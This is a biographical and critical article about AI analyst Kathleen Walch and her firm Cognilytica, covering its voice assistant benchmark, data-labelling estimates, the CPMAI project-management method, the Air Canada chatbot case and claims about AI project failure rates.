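# Kathleen Walch: Cognilytica co-founder, AI analyst and podcaster

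## From marketing to an AI analyst firm, to 2019

Kathleen Walch is an American analyst, teacher and podcaster who advises companies and public agencies on using artificial intelligence (AI). In 2017 she and Ron Schmelzer founded Cognilytica, a small research firm covering the AI market. A year later they developed CPMAI (Cognitive Project Management for AI), a method for running AI projects. The Project Management Institute (PMI), a professional association for project managers, bought Cognilytica in September 2024, and Walch became a director at PMI. She works from the Washington–Baltimore area, according to her profile on Thinkers360, a directory of business speakers. She is known mainly for CPMAI and its certificate, and for *AI Today*, a podcast she has hosted since 2017.

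### Marketing, HourlyBee and TechBreakfast

Walch came to AI from marketing. *Kathleen Walch*, a biography on TechTarget, a technology news site to which she contributed, lists a marketing degree from "Loyola University" but doesn't specify which one. Several American universities have that name, including ones in Baltimore, Chicago and New Orleans. Baltimore would fit the rest of her career, but that is a guess.

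The first job listed in Walch's biography is at Harte Hanks, a direct marketing company, where she managed large mail campaigns for well-known clients. She then founded HourlyBee, an online scheduling system for home services, where she learned to market a product on a small budget and manage staff. The biography gives no dates for either job and doesn't mention what became of HourlyBee. According to the biography, her background in marketing and data helped shape CPMAI.

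Walch came to the AI industry through TechBreakfast, a monthly morning event at which companies demonstrated what they were building. Schmelzer had started it while running a Baltimore software company called Bizelo. UMBC's *Baltimore Tech Breakfast* describes the format as "Show and Tell for Adults", with free entry, sponsors and no slide talks, running for two hours from eight o'clock. According to *Meet TechBreakfast*, an article on the local technology news site Technical.ly, the series spread from Baltimore to nearby Columbia and Washington, and then to Philadelphia in April 2013. Schmelzer told the site that he wanted biotech, energy, robotics and aerospace on the programme as well as software. He was still running it on the side, though he said it was turning into a business of its own.

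Walch worked with him on the events before they founded Cognilytica. She told Kimberly Nevala, the host of Pondering AI, that around 2016 and 2017 they began to see a lot of AI demonstrations and concluded that "there's something here", so they set up what she called a boutique analyst firm. This is a founder's account given some years later, but it is plausible, because someone who watches start-ups pitch every month gets an early, if rather optimistic, view of what is coming to market. The demonstrations could not show whether the products worked once customers had bought them, and much of Cognilytica's later research concerned that question.

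### What an analyst firm sells

An industry analyst firm studies a technology market and sells what it learns as reports, advice or training. Its customers include technology buyers, such as a bank deciding which chatbot supplier to trust, and suppliers that want to know how they compare with rivals and what buyers will pay for.

Subscriptions are a common source of income for analyst firms. Omdia, a larger analyst firm, limits its comparison of AI assistants to subscribers. Forrester, another, published the headline result of its own test in *Voice Assistants Cannot Answer All Your Questions* and kept the full findings for clients. Analyst firms also write papers that suppliers hand out to potential customers. Cloudera, which sells data-management software, distributes a white paper by Cognilytica on the importance of getting data right.

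A firm that earns money from suppliers may go easy on them, or may find that the market for their products is large and growing. That doesn't make its research wrong, but it is a reason to ask how the firm got its numbers. Cognilytica's methods differed a good deal between its two best-documented early projects.

In October 2017, Cognilytica was a partner in an AI summit held by New York University's engineering school and Future Labs, a start-up programme. By January 2018 it had a "Cognilytica AI Positioning Matrix", to which Walch and Schmelzer devoted an episode of their podcast.

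### The start of AI Today

The podcast is about as old as the firm. The first episode, AI Today's *Why Does AI Matter?*, has no date on its host's page. The third, AI Today's *Have predictions for AI in 2017 Come True?* (2017), came out on 20 September 2017. The tenth, which the firm posted as Cognilytica's *AI, Universities and the Knowledge Gap with Steve Kuyan of Future Labs* (2017), came out seven weeks later, on 8 November. If the show was weekly from the beginning, it started around 6 September.

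Schmelzer told Nevala that AI Today was always about what people were doing with AI today, hence the name. In the show's standing description, the hosts cut through hype to find out what is happening with "adoption and implementation". Early episodes mixed interviews with explanations by the two hosts. Guests in January and February 2018 included ING's global head of credit trading and a manager from a Google in-house incubator, and one episode covered augmented intelligence, Walch's term for AI that helps people do their jobs without replacing them. According to Schmelzer, he and Walch recorded the show while advising clients who were trying to put AI into production, and the idea for a project method grew out of both.

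### The Voice Assistant Benchmark

On 31 July 2018 Cognilytica released its Voice Assistant Benchmark, a test of Amazon's Alexa, Google Home, Apple's Siri and Microsoft's Cortana. Walch and Schmelzer wanted to know how intelligent the software behind these products was. A voice assistant turns speech into text, works out what the user wants, finds an answer and reads it aloud. The firm avoided the usual term "smart speakers" because the speaker is only the front end, and the software that answers runs in the supplier's data centres.

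They explained the method at SpeechTEK 2019, a conference for the speech technology industry. As Schmelzer described it in Speech Technology's *Benchmarking Voice Assistants, Pt. 1*, the 2018 test had ten categories of ten questions each. Ten calibration questions came on top: some that every assistant should get right, and some that every assistant should get wrong. The analysts then put each response into one of four categories:

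- Category 0: the assistant did not understand, or could not help.
- Category 1: it gave a wrong answer.
- Category 2: it gave a long, rambling answer and left the listener to find the right part.
- Category 3: it gave the correct answer.

Only Category 3 counted as adequate, as Mind Matters' *Alexa Really Does Not Understand Us* explains in its commentary on the 2019 round.

Most of the questions were ones people would rarely ask each other. Speech Technology's *Benchmarking Voice Assistants, Pt. 3* includes the comparison question "What's bigger, an ant or a tiger?" Another question asked for the nearest star. Alexa correctly named the sun, while Google chose Alpha Centauri and quoted a passage from a space website. Walch remarked that many people say the moon, which is also wrong.

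*Benchmarking Voice Assistants, Pt. 4* tested cause and effect. Alexa could not say what happens when you melt ice, and Cortana read out a sentence about the ice's framework collapsing that eventually mentioned liquid water. *Benchmarking Voice Assistants, Pt. 5* tested reasoning, with questions including "Is a dead person alive?" Siri and Alexa answered no, and Google said it was sorry but did not understand. None of the three could say how many eggs there are in a box of a dozen. Siri offered a web search, Alexa gave world egg production for 2009, and Google described boxes of 100 and 180.

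Other questions tested emotional sense and common sense. In *Benchmarking Voice Assistants, Pt. 6*, Alexa could not say whether to send a congratulations notice for a friend's funeral. Siri answered an offer to shoot the breeze with "Who, me?" but did best on slang, the topic of *Benchmarking Voice Assistants, Pt. 7*.

Walch had a business reason for asking these questions. Companies were building their own applications on top of these assistants, and developers could not assume that the platform would handle basic facts, such as what ice does. Hospitals had begun to put assistants in patients' rooms. She had no objection to patients using them to raise the bed or turn off the lights. But a patient might also ask whether it was safe to take Tylenol, and she warned that a wrong answer was "potentially deadly".

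The analysts asked the questions in a synthetic voice because some of the interns running the test were not native English speakers and Walch wanted to keep accents from affecting it. The voices came from Polly, Amazon's own speech service, which was an awkward choice because Amazon's Alexa won the contest. The choice of voice also affected the answers. When one voice asked Cortana for 10 + 10, Cortana described a climate charity called 10:10, but it answered 20 when the analysts switched to a different voice. Schmelzer said that Cortana failed with half of the standard voices they tried, and he inferred that Microsoft had trained its speech recognition on too narrow a range of speakers. Microsoft replied that its engineers could not reproduce the error, and Walch pointed to the video. The firm had filmed every question and answer and put the results online, which is more than most analyst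 firms do. Still, the test was meant to measure understanding, and its results partly depended on how well each assistant recognized the synthetic voice.

The results for both years come from TechTarget's *Full benefits of voice assistant tech yet to be realized*. The last column is calculated from the 2019 percentages.

| Assistant | Adequate answers, 2018 | Adequate answers, 2019 | Implied number out of 144, 2019 |
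|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Alexa | 25% | 34.7% | 50 |
| Google | 23% | 34.0% | 49 |
| Microsoft Cortana | 12% | 31.9% | 46 |
| Apple Siri | 11% | 24.3% | 35 |

TechTarget and Mind Matters both describe the test as 120 questions in 12 categories, but none of the four percentages for 2019 matches a whole number of answers out of 120. The only total below 250 that fits all four is 144. Twelve questions in each of the 12 categories would make 144, so perhaps Cognilytica enlarged the set and the published description was not updated. Or perhaps it counted some extra questions in the total. Neither article explains the difference.

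The questions changed between 2018 and 2019, and the number of categories went from ten to twelve. The 2019 round included "Should I put a wool sweater in the dryer?" and a question about Paul trying to phone George without success, in which the assistant had to work out that "he" meant Paul. The assistants' better results in 2019 therefore reflect both improved assistants and different questions, and no published figure separates the two.

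The suppliers could also repair individual answers. Walch said at SpeechTEK that in 2018 she thought no device could answer what colour red and blue make, and that at least Google Home and Alexa could now do so. Amazon had introduced a feature that collected questions Alexa could not answer and answered them later. In Speech Technology's *Benchmarking Voice Assistants, Pt. 8*, Schmelzer said Amazon announced it within about two weeks of the 2018 results and wondered whether the benchmark had prompted it. He offered no evidence beyond the timing. During the 2019 test, the analysts saw Alexa's response to one question go from Category 0 to Category 3 after they had asked it several times. If the total was 144, Alexa beat Google that year by one answer, and the repaired response would account for the whole lead if Cognilytica counted it.

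The analysts designed the test to produce low scores. Schmelzer said that he and Walch were looking for the edge of the assistants' abilities and were "counting on a significant amount of failure", since otherwise the questions would have been too easy. He also told the conference that some of the questions were hard even for people. In Forbes, however, he wrote that an elementary school pupil should be able to answer them and that the assistants would all get a failing grade, as quoted by Mind Matters. His first account is a better guide to Alexa's score of 34.7%, which means that it handled about a third of a set of questions chosen to be hard for the assistants.

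Other testers found the assistants similarly weak, though they disagreed about whether the assistants were improving. Forrester asked the same four assistants 180 shopping and service questions, such as which waterproof mascara is best, and got answers to 35%. A 2019 study by the consultancy Perficient Digital, reported by Search Engine Land, found that accuracy had fallen on every device, and most for Cortana, which had gained the most in Cognilytica's test. The two results may be compatible, because Cortana was attempting more questions than before. An assistant that guesses more often can get more answers right in total while getting a larger share of its attempts wrong.

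In AI Today's *Benchmarking the Voice Assistants 2.0* (2019), Walch and Schmelzer discussed the second round of the benchmark and again found the assistants lacking in intelligence. Assistants built on large language models now easily handle everyday questions like those in the benchmark, and newer tests, such as the one in Hume's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ*, rate voice systems on how human their conversation is.

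### Labelled data and the 80% figure

The benchmark led Walch and Schmelzer into an argument with Amazon over whether humans were doing Alexa's work. Amazon had announced that 10,000 employees worked on Alexa, and in 2019 it emerged that humans were listening to parts of customers' conversations. Walch joked at SpeechTEK that this might be what the 10,000 were doing. Schmelzer said Amazon had objected when he and Walch implied that Alexa was "pseudo-AI", with a human secretly doing the work, and had insisted that its staff only improved the system. He gave Amazon some credit for that. Walch added that the number of humans would need to fall over time.

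Amazon's defence describes how most machine learning worked in those years. To build software that recognises cats, a developer collects thousands of photos and has people mark each one "cat" or "not cat", a step called data labelling, rather than writing rules for what a cat looks like. The software guesses an answer for each photo using a large set of internal numbers that start out more or less random. A training program compares the guess with the human label and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds the guesses are mostly right, and the developer tests the software on labelled photos not used in training. The software copies the labels, including their mistakes, and if every cat in the collection is on a sofa, it may learn to recognise sofas instead of cats.

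Cognilytica's other well-known early study was about what this work costs. According to TechTarget's *Data preparation for machine learning still requires humans*, the firm found in 2019 that companies spend over 80% of the time on their AI projects collecting, cleaning and labelling data. Building the model and putting it to use share what is left. The study also valued the markets that had grown up around the problem:

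- Tools for preparing data for AI: over $500 million at the time, rising to $1.2 billion by the end of 2023.
- Labelling by outside contractors: $150 million in 2018, rising to over $1 billion by 2023.
- Labelling by companies' own staff: over $750 million in 2018, rising to over $2 billion by the end of 2023.

These forecasts imply growth of about 46% a year for outside labelling and 22% for in-house labelling. Contractors' share of the total would rise from roughly a sixth to a third. Companies that hired contractors still had to support the labelling, and spent twice as much on that as on the labelling itself.

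TechTarget's article doesn't explain how Cognilytica arrived at 80%. It gives no sample, no survey and no description of how anyone measured the time. It says that preparing data involves far more steps than building a model, but this doesn't show how much time each takes. The article is also not an outside assessment, because Walch contributed to the same site. It credits the findings to the firm and not to any particular analyst, so there is no basis for attributing the figure to Walch herself.

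Similar figures had circulated since at least 2014, when Steve Lohr of The New York Times reported estimates that data scientists spent 50 to 80 percent of their time collecting and preparing data. Cognilytica's figure also varied between sources. KDnuggets' *High-Quality AI And Machine Learning Data Labeling At Scale* (2019), tagged with the name of the labelling company CloudFactory, gives the firm's estimate as "as much as 80%", whereas TechTarget reported 80% as a minimum. The white paper that Cloudera distributes again gives "over 80%" and cites the 2020 edition of Cognilytica's report. Companies that sell labelling or data software had a commercial interest in repeating the number.

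A survey from the same year gives a weaker result. Figure Eight, another labelling company, found that 73.5% of technical staff spent at least a quarter of their time managing, cleaning or labelling data. That doesn't contradict Cognilytica, since a quarter is only the minimum and the survey measured employees' time rather than a project's total hours. But Figure Eight had the same commercial interest in a high number, and its result is far from establishing 80%. The safer conclusion is that preparing data took up a large part of most AI projects in 2019, but nobody had shown how large.

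The forecasts are just as hard to check, because the size of each market in 2023 depends on which products count as data preparation tools for AI and which contractors count as labellers. TechTarget's article names a few examples, including Trifacta and Paxata for tools and iMerit and CloudFactory for labelling. It doesn't list all the companies counted in the totals, so nobody outside the firm can tell whether the forecasts came true.

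## The CPMAI method and its courses, 2018 to 2024

Walch and Schmelzer developed CPMAI, a method for managing data-heavy projects, in 2018. Schmelzer told Pondering AI that they worked with government institutions and people in finance and other industries, but he didn't name any of them. Cognilytica was already selling the method when it published its 2019 study of data preparation. The founders argued that AI projects often fail because managers run them like ordinary software projects.

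### Why AI projects needed their own method

Schmelzer divides any technology project into the technology, the people and the process. For a website, the process is simply to design it and put it online. In an AI project, he said, "the data determines how the system works", so good people with good technology can still get a bad result. His example came from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, whose team built a system to read radiology images. It worked well at Stanford's hospital, but the same software failed at an older hospital down the street, where an older machine and slightly different procedures produced different images. Schmelzer suggested that the team might have done better to start with the older hospital's poorer images.

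Walch's reason was that AI is "probabilistic, not deterministic". If a payroll program gets someone's tax wrong, it has a fault that a programmer can find and fix. A trained model produces estimates based on its training examples, and some will be wrong even when the software works as intended. A project manager therefore can't promise a system without errors, and has to decide early how many errors the business can accept and who will catch them.

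Walch told the website The Digital Project Manager that many failures happen because AI specialists don't know basic project management and the project managers who join them treat AI like any other project.

Others outside Cognilytica have also criticised standard methods. Burdakov and Ahn (2025), of the chipmaker Intel, argue in *Is PMBOK Guide the Right Fit for AI?* that PMI's standard guide has gaps for projects that depend on complex data and repeated experiments. The research institute RAND interviewed 65 AI experts for a 2024 study, which ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* describes in detail. Many of them said that agile development, in which programmers work in short fixed periods called sprints, can suit AI badly because nobody knows how long exploring the data will take. But RAND recommended letting teams adapt their own processes, which is quite different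 from recommending a packaged method with a certificate.

### The seven patterns of AI

When Cognilytica started, Walch told Pondering AI, people kept getting stuck on what counts as AI, a term with no agreed definition. She and Schmelzer decided to ask instead what a system was for. They sorted the uses they had studied into seven patterns, which they presented in AI Today Podcast's *The Seven Patterns of AI* (2019), released on 17 April:

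- Hyperpersonalisation treats each person as an individual, as when a course adapts to one pupil.
- Conversation covers machines that communicate with people in human language, such as chatbots, and machines that help people communicate, such as translation tools.
- Patterns and anomalies covers systems that learn what is normal and flag what isn't, such as card fraud.
- Recognition turns images, sound or handwriting into data that other software can use, as in transcribing a recording.
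- Autonomous systems perceive, decide and act with little human help. A self-driving car is the usual example.
- Goal-driven systems learn by trial and error to earn a reward, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did.
- Predictive analytics forecasts something, such as next month's demand, for a human who then makes the decision.

The patterns help most at the start of a project, when the request is still vague. Suppose a company wants to "use AI on invoices". It might want to read scanned invoices (recognition), spot suspicious ones (anomalies) or forecast which customers will pay late (prediction). Each needs different data. If the company only wants to total the invoices, no pattern applies and ordinary software will do.

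But a project that matches a pattern may not need AI. One of RAND's interviewees said managers sometimes told his teams to apply AI to data that a few if-then rules would have handled. Such a task could fit the anomaly pattern and still waste a data scientist's time.

The patterns also overlap. *Understanding the Seven Patterns of AI* (Walch and Schmelzer, 2024), the pair's fullest account, lists predictive maintenance under anomalies and predicting equipment failures under predictive analytics, though these are much the same job. Optimising the use of resources appears under both predictive analytics and goal-driven systems. The patterns overlap partly because six of them describe what a system does for its users, while the goal-driven pattern mostly describes how it learns.

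Language-model agents are harder to classify. These are language models that can operate other software and carry out a task in several steps, such as rebooking a passenger after a cancelled flight. Walch and Schmelzer put generative AI under conversation, software agents under autonomous systems, and agents that learn from rewards under goal-driven systems, so the rebooking agent could belong to all three. Autonomous systems is probably the best fit, because changing the booking distinguishes the agent from a chatbot. If it dealt with a hotel's software agent instead of a person, it would fall outside the conversation pattern, which excludes exchanges between machines.

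Walch and Schmelzer accept that most real systems combine patterns. They give the example of a chatbot that helps customers choose a product, which needs conversation to talk with them, hyperpersonalisation to tailor its advice and perhaps prediction to anticipate what they will want next. This makes the scheme more useful as a checklist than as a classification. The team building the rebooking agent would have to ask whether its answers are right, what it may do without approval and what its training rewarded. But the number of projects counted under each pattern would depend on who sorted them.

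### The six phases and CRISP-DM

CPMAI takes its structure from CRISP-DM, the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining. Data mining means searching large collections of data for useful patterns. According to Data Science PM's *What is CRISP DM?*, CRISP-DM came out in 1999 and became the most common method for data mining, analytics and data science projects. It was still in use, although Schmelzer said he and Walch had to "resurrect an old methodology".

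The questions in the table are based on what Schmelzer told Pondering AI and on *6 Phases to Run a Successful AI Project* (Walch and Schmelzer, 2025).

| CPMAI phase | What the team must answer | CRISP-DM phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Business understanding | What problem are we solving, and is AI the right solution? | Business understanding |
| 2. Data understanding | What data do we need, can we get it, and does it reflect real conditions? | Data understanding |
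| 3. Data preparation | How do we clean, label and standardise the data? | Data preparation |
| 4. Model development | Which model suits this problem and this data? | Modelling |
| 5. Model evaluation | Does the model work reliably and meet the business goal? | Evaluation |
| 6. Model operationalisation | How do we put it to use, and how do we monitor it? | Deployment |

The team chooses its model only in the fourth phase. Walch and Schmelzer warn that projects which pick a model before agreeing on business goals risk failure. They also expect teams to go back to earlier phases, because a poor result in evaluation may show that the data needs more work or that the original goal was wrong.

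CRISP-DM already had teams moving back and forth between phases and continuing the work after deployment, according to the summary of its guide in *Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining*. TechTarget's *Cognilytica expands on CRISP DM model for AI project management* reports Walch's complaint that the older method "is not AI-specific and is missing some AI details". To supply those details, Cognilytica drew on agile development, Microsoft's Team Data Science Process, introduced in 2016, and practices from AI systems already in use. It also added its own material on training and evaluating models.

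CPMAI is best understood as CRISP-DM adapted for AI, with an accompanying course. Its additions include picking one or more of the seven patterns in phase 1, labeling data in phase 3, checking fairness in phase 5 and setting up monitoring in phase 6. PMI (2025) says CPMAI goes further than CRISP-DM by building governance, ethical oversight and business alignment into every phase. Governance and ethical oversight draw on Cognilytica's trustworthy AI framework. Business alignment is less novel, since CRISP-DM also begins with the needs of the business.

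### Drift

Phase 6 has no natural end, because a model that works on launch day may not work a year later. Walch distinguishes data drift, a change in the data going into a system, from model drift, a decline in the model's performance. A model's forecasts can become wrong even if its software hasn't changed. For example, a model that forecasts train passengers from five years of weekday commuting data will keep predicting full Friday trains after half the commuters start working from home on Fridays.

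This is why Walch says AI is never "set it and forget it". Someone has to keep comparing the system's answers with what happened, and retrain the model on newer data when the errors grow.

Nevala, who was interviewing them, suggested another problem, which she called "people drift". A system that succeeds in changing how people behave undermines the data it learned from. A good fraud detector, for instance, may drive thieves to methods that weren't in its training data. Schmelzer called this a big insight and said nobody had thought about it explicitly.

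### Air Canada's chatbot

Walch's favourite warnings are "ripped from the headlines", and in that interview she used the example of Air Canada's chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal set out the facts in its small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. While looking to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought two one-way tickets and applied for the refund on 17 November. Air Canada refused to pay. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot, an employee admitted that the chatbot had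 used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem to update the chatbot.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. He made two $10 arithmetic errors, both in the airline's favour, so by his own reasoning the damages should have been $670.88.

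Walch said Air Canada had wanted a large language model on its website, but that may be wrong. The airline gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, and Moffatt used it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It may have been an older type that picks from replies written by staff, in which case a person made the mistake and it had little to do with probabilistic AI. The decision also doesn't show drift, because it doesn't record whether the reply had ever been correct. The case is better evidence for testing a chatbot before launch and checking it afterwards.

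A team using CPMAI to build a similar chatbot would start with the business need. The airline presumably wants to answer common questions without adding staff, which fits the conversation pattern. The team should also ask whether AI has to answer every question. A refund policy is a fixed text, so linking to it may be safer than having the chatbot paraphrase it.

In phase 2, the team would list the fare rules, policy pages and past customer questions that the chatbot needs, and find out who keeps each one up to date. They could find a contradiction about bereavement refunds at this stage. In phase 3, staff would remove outdated rules, settle on one correct version and write test questions with approved answers, including "Can I claim after I've flown?"

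The team would wait until phase 4 to choose between fixed replies, a language model that consults the approved pages, and a mix of the two. In phase 5, it would ask the chatbot the test questions and compare its replies with the approved answers.

A good accuracy score may not be enough to show that a chatbot is fit for use. For example, a chatbot that answers 10,000 questions a month with 95% accuracy gives 500 wrong answers. If the team measured that 95% on only 200 randomly chosen test questions, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 92% to 98%, which means 200 to 800 wrong answers a month. If one in every hundred of the 500 wrong answers cost as much as Moffatt's damages, the total would be about $3,250 a month, which a company might decide was cheaper than hiring staff. The same error rate could be unacceptable elsewhere, as in Walch's earlier example of a hospital patient asking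 about Tylenol, so the team has to look at which answers are wrong as well as how many.

In phase 6, the team would review samples of real conversations, pass difficult cases to staff and repeat the tests whenever a policy changed. Air Canada's admission came 89 days after the chatbot's reply, and only because a customer had kept a screenshot.

### Courses, certificates and users

Cognilytica sold CPMAI mainly as training. Walch was a lead instructor and held the firm's highest certificate herself, according to her biography on TechTarget. There were three levels, which Schmelzer confirmed in a discussion on the website ProjectManagement.com:

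- CPMAI covered the method and the basics of AI and machine learning.
- CPMAI+ added big data, data science and robotic process automation, which is software that carries out repetitive office tasks.
- CPMAI+E added ethical and trustworthy AI.

Careershifters' course listing *Cognilytica* describes 27 hours of self-paced lessons with automatically graded exercises, a workbook, a checklist for each phase and a year's membership. Students could also choose live teaching. Cognitive World's *Seven Patterns of AI Mini-Course* advertised a free introduction from Cognilytica.

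PMI's *Cognitive Project Management in AI (CPMAI)™ v7 Certification* lists 20 lessons, 22 hours of content and a two-hour exam with 100 questions. For the next level up, PMI's *Cognitive Project Management in AI (CPMAI)™ PLUS Certified Professional* lists 28 lessons, 36 hours of content and a two-and-a-half-hour exam with 110 questions. Students sat the exam on Cognilytica's own learning site, and the small firm also designed the method and taught the courses.

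In the ProjectManagement.com discussion *Cognitive Project Management for AI (CPMAI)*, Danny asked why the certificate cost so much more than most of PMI's others. Schmelzer replied that Cognilytica's old prices had stayed in place after the sale until that day, 1 November 2024, when PMI matched them to its own. Danny also noted that Cognilytica's website promised that a certificate for a particular version would never expire, but the *Certification* entry in O*NET OnLine, an American government database of occupations, lists renewal every three years. The two may describe different versions of the certificate.

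It is less clear who used the method at work. Walch's biography says Fortune 1000 companies and government agencies worldwide use CPMAI, but doesn't name any. One named user, Christina Kucek of the IT services company CAI, said in the AI Today Podcast episode *Applying CPMAI Methodology to AI Projects* that the training gave her the knowledge, vocabulary and credibility she wanted for her work on automation projects. The podcast was run by Cognilytica, which had certified her, and she mostly described a benefit to her own career.

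### Do 80% of AI projects fail?

Schmelzer's case for CPMAI relied on the failure rate of AI projects. "As you know, 80% of AI projects fail," he told Nevala, adding that nobody who has spent that much time and effort wants to take the risk. Walch gave The Digital Project Manager a range of 70% to 80%. Both figures are unrelated to the firm's estimate that data preparation takes over 80% of project time.

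Schmelzer gave no source, but similar figures had circulated for years. Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* traces the popular claim that 85% of AI projects fail to a 2018 forecast by Gartner, a large analyst firm. But Gartner's forecast, as quoted in Engineering News' *CIOs plan to implement AI, but should focus on learning*, was that through 2022, 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in the data, the algorithms or the teams managing them. That is different from failing, since a project can produce some biased results and still make money. There were also few AI projects in use to measure at the time. A survey that Gartner (2018) published in the same month as the forecast found that only 4% of chief information officers had put AI to use.

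RAND's 2024 study is the other common source. It cited estimates that more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other technology projects. RAND did not measure this rate, and its 65 interviews about why projects fail could not have shown it. Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* nevertheless presented the number as RAND's own finding.

RAND's interviews support much of Walch and Schmelzer's diagnosis. The experts described managers who asked for the wrong thing, such as the price that would sell the most items when the business needed the one with the best profit margin. They also described companies with plenty of data of the wrong kind, such as an online shop that had recorded what customers clicked on but not what else was on the screen. These are failures of business understanding and data understanding, the first two phases of CPMAI.

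Reported failure rates vary widely between surveys, depending on who is asked and what is counted. In October 2018 Gartner (2018) reported that about 70% of 307 digital commerce organisations called their AI projects very or extremely successful. These organisations were already using or testing AI and rated their own projects, so the figure is probably too high. In November 2025 Walch (2025), in *Why your AI projects keep failing*, a commentary for Fortune, cited a 95% figure from MIT's *State of AI in Business 2025* to argue that very few organisations were seeing a return.

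That same month Gartner began a survey of 782 leaders in IT infrastructure and operations. Gartner (2026) found that 28% of their AI uses fully succeeded and met expectations for return on investment, while 20% failed outright. Schmelzer's 80% failure rate is believable only if failure means anything short of full success, which would put the rate in Gartner's survey at 72%.

### Whether CPMAI improves results

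Even if the failure rate were correct, it would not show that CPMAI reduces failures. No independent study appears to have compared projects that used the method with similar projects that didn't. The published evidence comes mainly from people with a stake in the method. Takegami and Kim, in *Using the CPMAI Methodology to Move Beyond AI Adoption to Business Value*, describe using it in their daily work, but they are PMI ambassadors writing for PMI. PMI (2024) discusses why AI projects fail and ends by recommending CPMAI training.

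Some of the habits CPMAI teaches have better support. Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* lists a poor choice of use, combined with a lack of business value, first among the causes. In a survey by Gartner (2025), 45% of leaders in organisations with a lot of AI experience said their AI projects stayed in use for at least three years, against 20% in organisations with little. Gartner linked this to choosing projects for business value and technical feasibility, which is roughly what phase 1 requires. But experienced organisations may also have more money and better staff, and Gartner wasn't testing CPMAI.

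CRISP-DM's popularity complicates the sales argument. If CRISP-DM really is the most common method for data science, many of the projects in those discouraging statistics probably followed some version of the same six phases. CPMAI's advantage would then have to come from what Walch and Schmelzer added, or from training people to follow the phases properly, and nobody seems to have tested either.

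## Columns, podcast and advisory groups, 2019 to 2024

While Cognilytica sold courses, Walch also produced a lot of free writing and audio. According to her TechTarget biography, she wrote regularly for Forbes and contributed to TechTarget's site on business uses of AI. Her Forbes columns ran under the Cognitive World name, and Cognitive World also reposted them. The columns on her contributor page there cover banking, farming, shopping and healthcare, and most explain to managers what AI could do for their industry.

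The free columns and podcast often promoted the firm's events and training. The healthcare column previewed an Enterprise Data & AI talk that a GE Healthcare executive was due to give in May 2022, and the podcast's episode notes linked to CPMAI training. This is normal marketing for a small firm, but someone who came across the same claim in a report, a column and a podcast could think it was better supported than it was.

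### Jobs

In *Is AI A Job Killer Or Job Creator?*, Walch (2019) argued that AI would end many jobs but that new kinds of work would replace them. She expected trouble for truck drivers, call centre staff and people who move paperwork around.

Her evidence was mostly historical. Washing machines and dishwashers ended domestic service as a major American employer, and computers later replaced rooms full of secretaries. Neither change caused mass unemployment, because other occupations had grown. Amazon also employed more warehouse workers than ever, despite its heavy use of automation.

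Walch conceded that jobs for data scientists and robotics engineers would not make up for the lost driving and call centre jobs. She expected the new work to come from occupations nobody had thought of yet, as social media marketing once was. In her view, people predict a net loss of jobs because they can see which ones are going but can't picture the ones to come. She wrote that such a loss was "simply not the case". Her argument explains why people might be too pessimistic but doesn't show that their prediction is wrong. Workers who lost jobs to earlier machines could move to work that machines couldn't do. If AI can learn the new occupations too, the history of earlier machines such as the washing machine is a poor guide to its effect on jobs.

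She also cited a 2018 Gallup poll. By her account, it found that 73% of Americans expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created, and over 90% expected it to destroy at least half of all jobs. If both figures are right, about one in six Americans expected AI to destroy at least half of all jobs but create at least as many as it destroyed, which is possible but odd.

Walch was looking 20 to 30 years ahead, so it is too early to say whether she was right. Ravi Kumar of the IT services company Cognizant told the World Economic Forum that in 2023 his company had expected AI to change the tasks within every job. That fits her column, but an employer can change every job and still need fewer people. Her example of programming as the modern successor to factory work has aged badly, because programmers now compete with language models that write code.

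By the time she spoke to Pondering AI in late 2024, Walch was advising senior managers to tell staff outright that they weren't bringing in AI to cut jobs. Nevala replied that staff had good reason to doubt such promises and that managers would have to prove them.

### Data engineers

In *The Changing Data Science And Data Engineering Tooling Environment* (2019), Walch advised most companies to employ more data engineers than data scientists. A data scientist uses statistics to find useful information in data. A data engineer writes the software that collects the data from different systems and cleans it. She compared them to a doctor and the phlebotomist who draws the blood. Each might be able to do the other's job, but the patient would prefer that they kept to their own. She credited the ideas to Jesse Anderson, who wrote a book on data engineering teams.

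Walch supported the advice by saying that data preparation and engineering make up 80% of an AI project. She gave no source, though the number matches Cognilytica's poorly documented estimate. Even if it were right, it wouldn't show whom to hire, because some of that work is labelling, which a company can give to contractors, and a radiologist will probably label scans better than an engineer.

The main advice has held up reasonably well. Snowflake, which sells data software, promotes research by MIT Technology Review in which 72% of technology leaders called data engineers integral to the business. That shows demand for data engineers but doesn't show how many a company needs for each data scientist. Her prediction that programs like Excel would let managers do basic data science without programming has held up better. In 2024 Schmelzer was telling Nevala that companies couldn't realistically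 ban AI because it was already inside Excel and PowerPoint.

### National AI strategies

In another column, Walch wrote that countries were adopting national AI strategies because governments could gain a competitive advantage from the technology. According to TechTarget's *The state of AI defined by global adoption and regulation*, Cognilytica had ranked countries in AI by their official strategies, government funding, research, venture capital and start-ups, and investment by established companies. France, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States tied for first place. China came just behind because its largest companies were investing less in AI than those in the leading countries.

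Few people would now put France and Israel level with the United States and ahead of China, where companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have become major developers of AI models. The analysis was also partly circular. Cognilytica found very strong research in 14 of the top 15 countries and inferred a link between research and its other measures, but research had helped put those countries in the top 15. Its finding that government funding doesn't necessarily bring strength in other areas is more useful, and is a reason not to expect too much from a national strategy.

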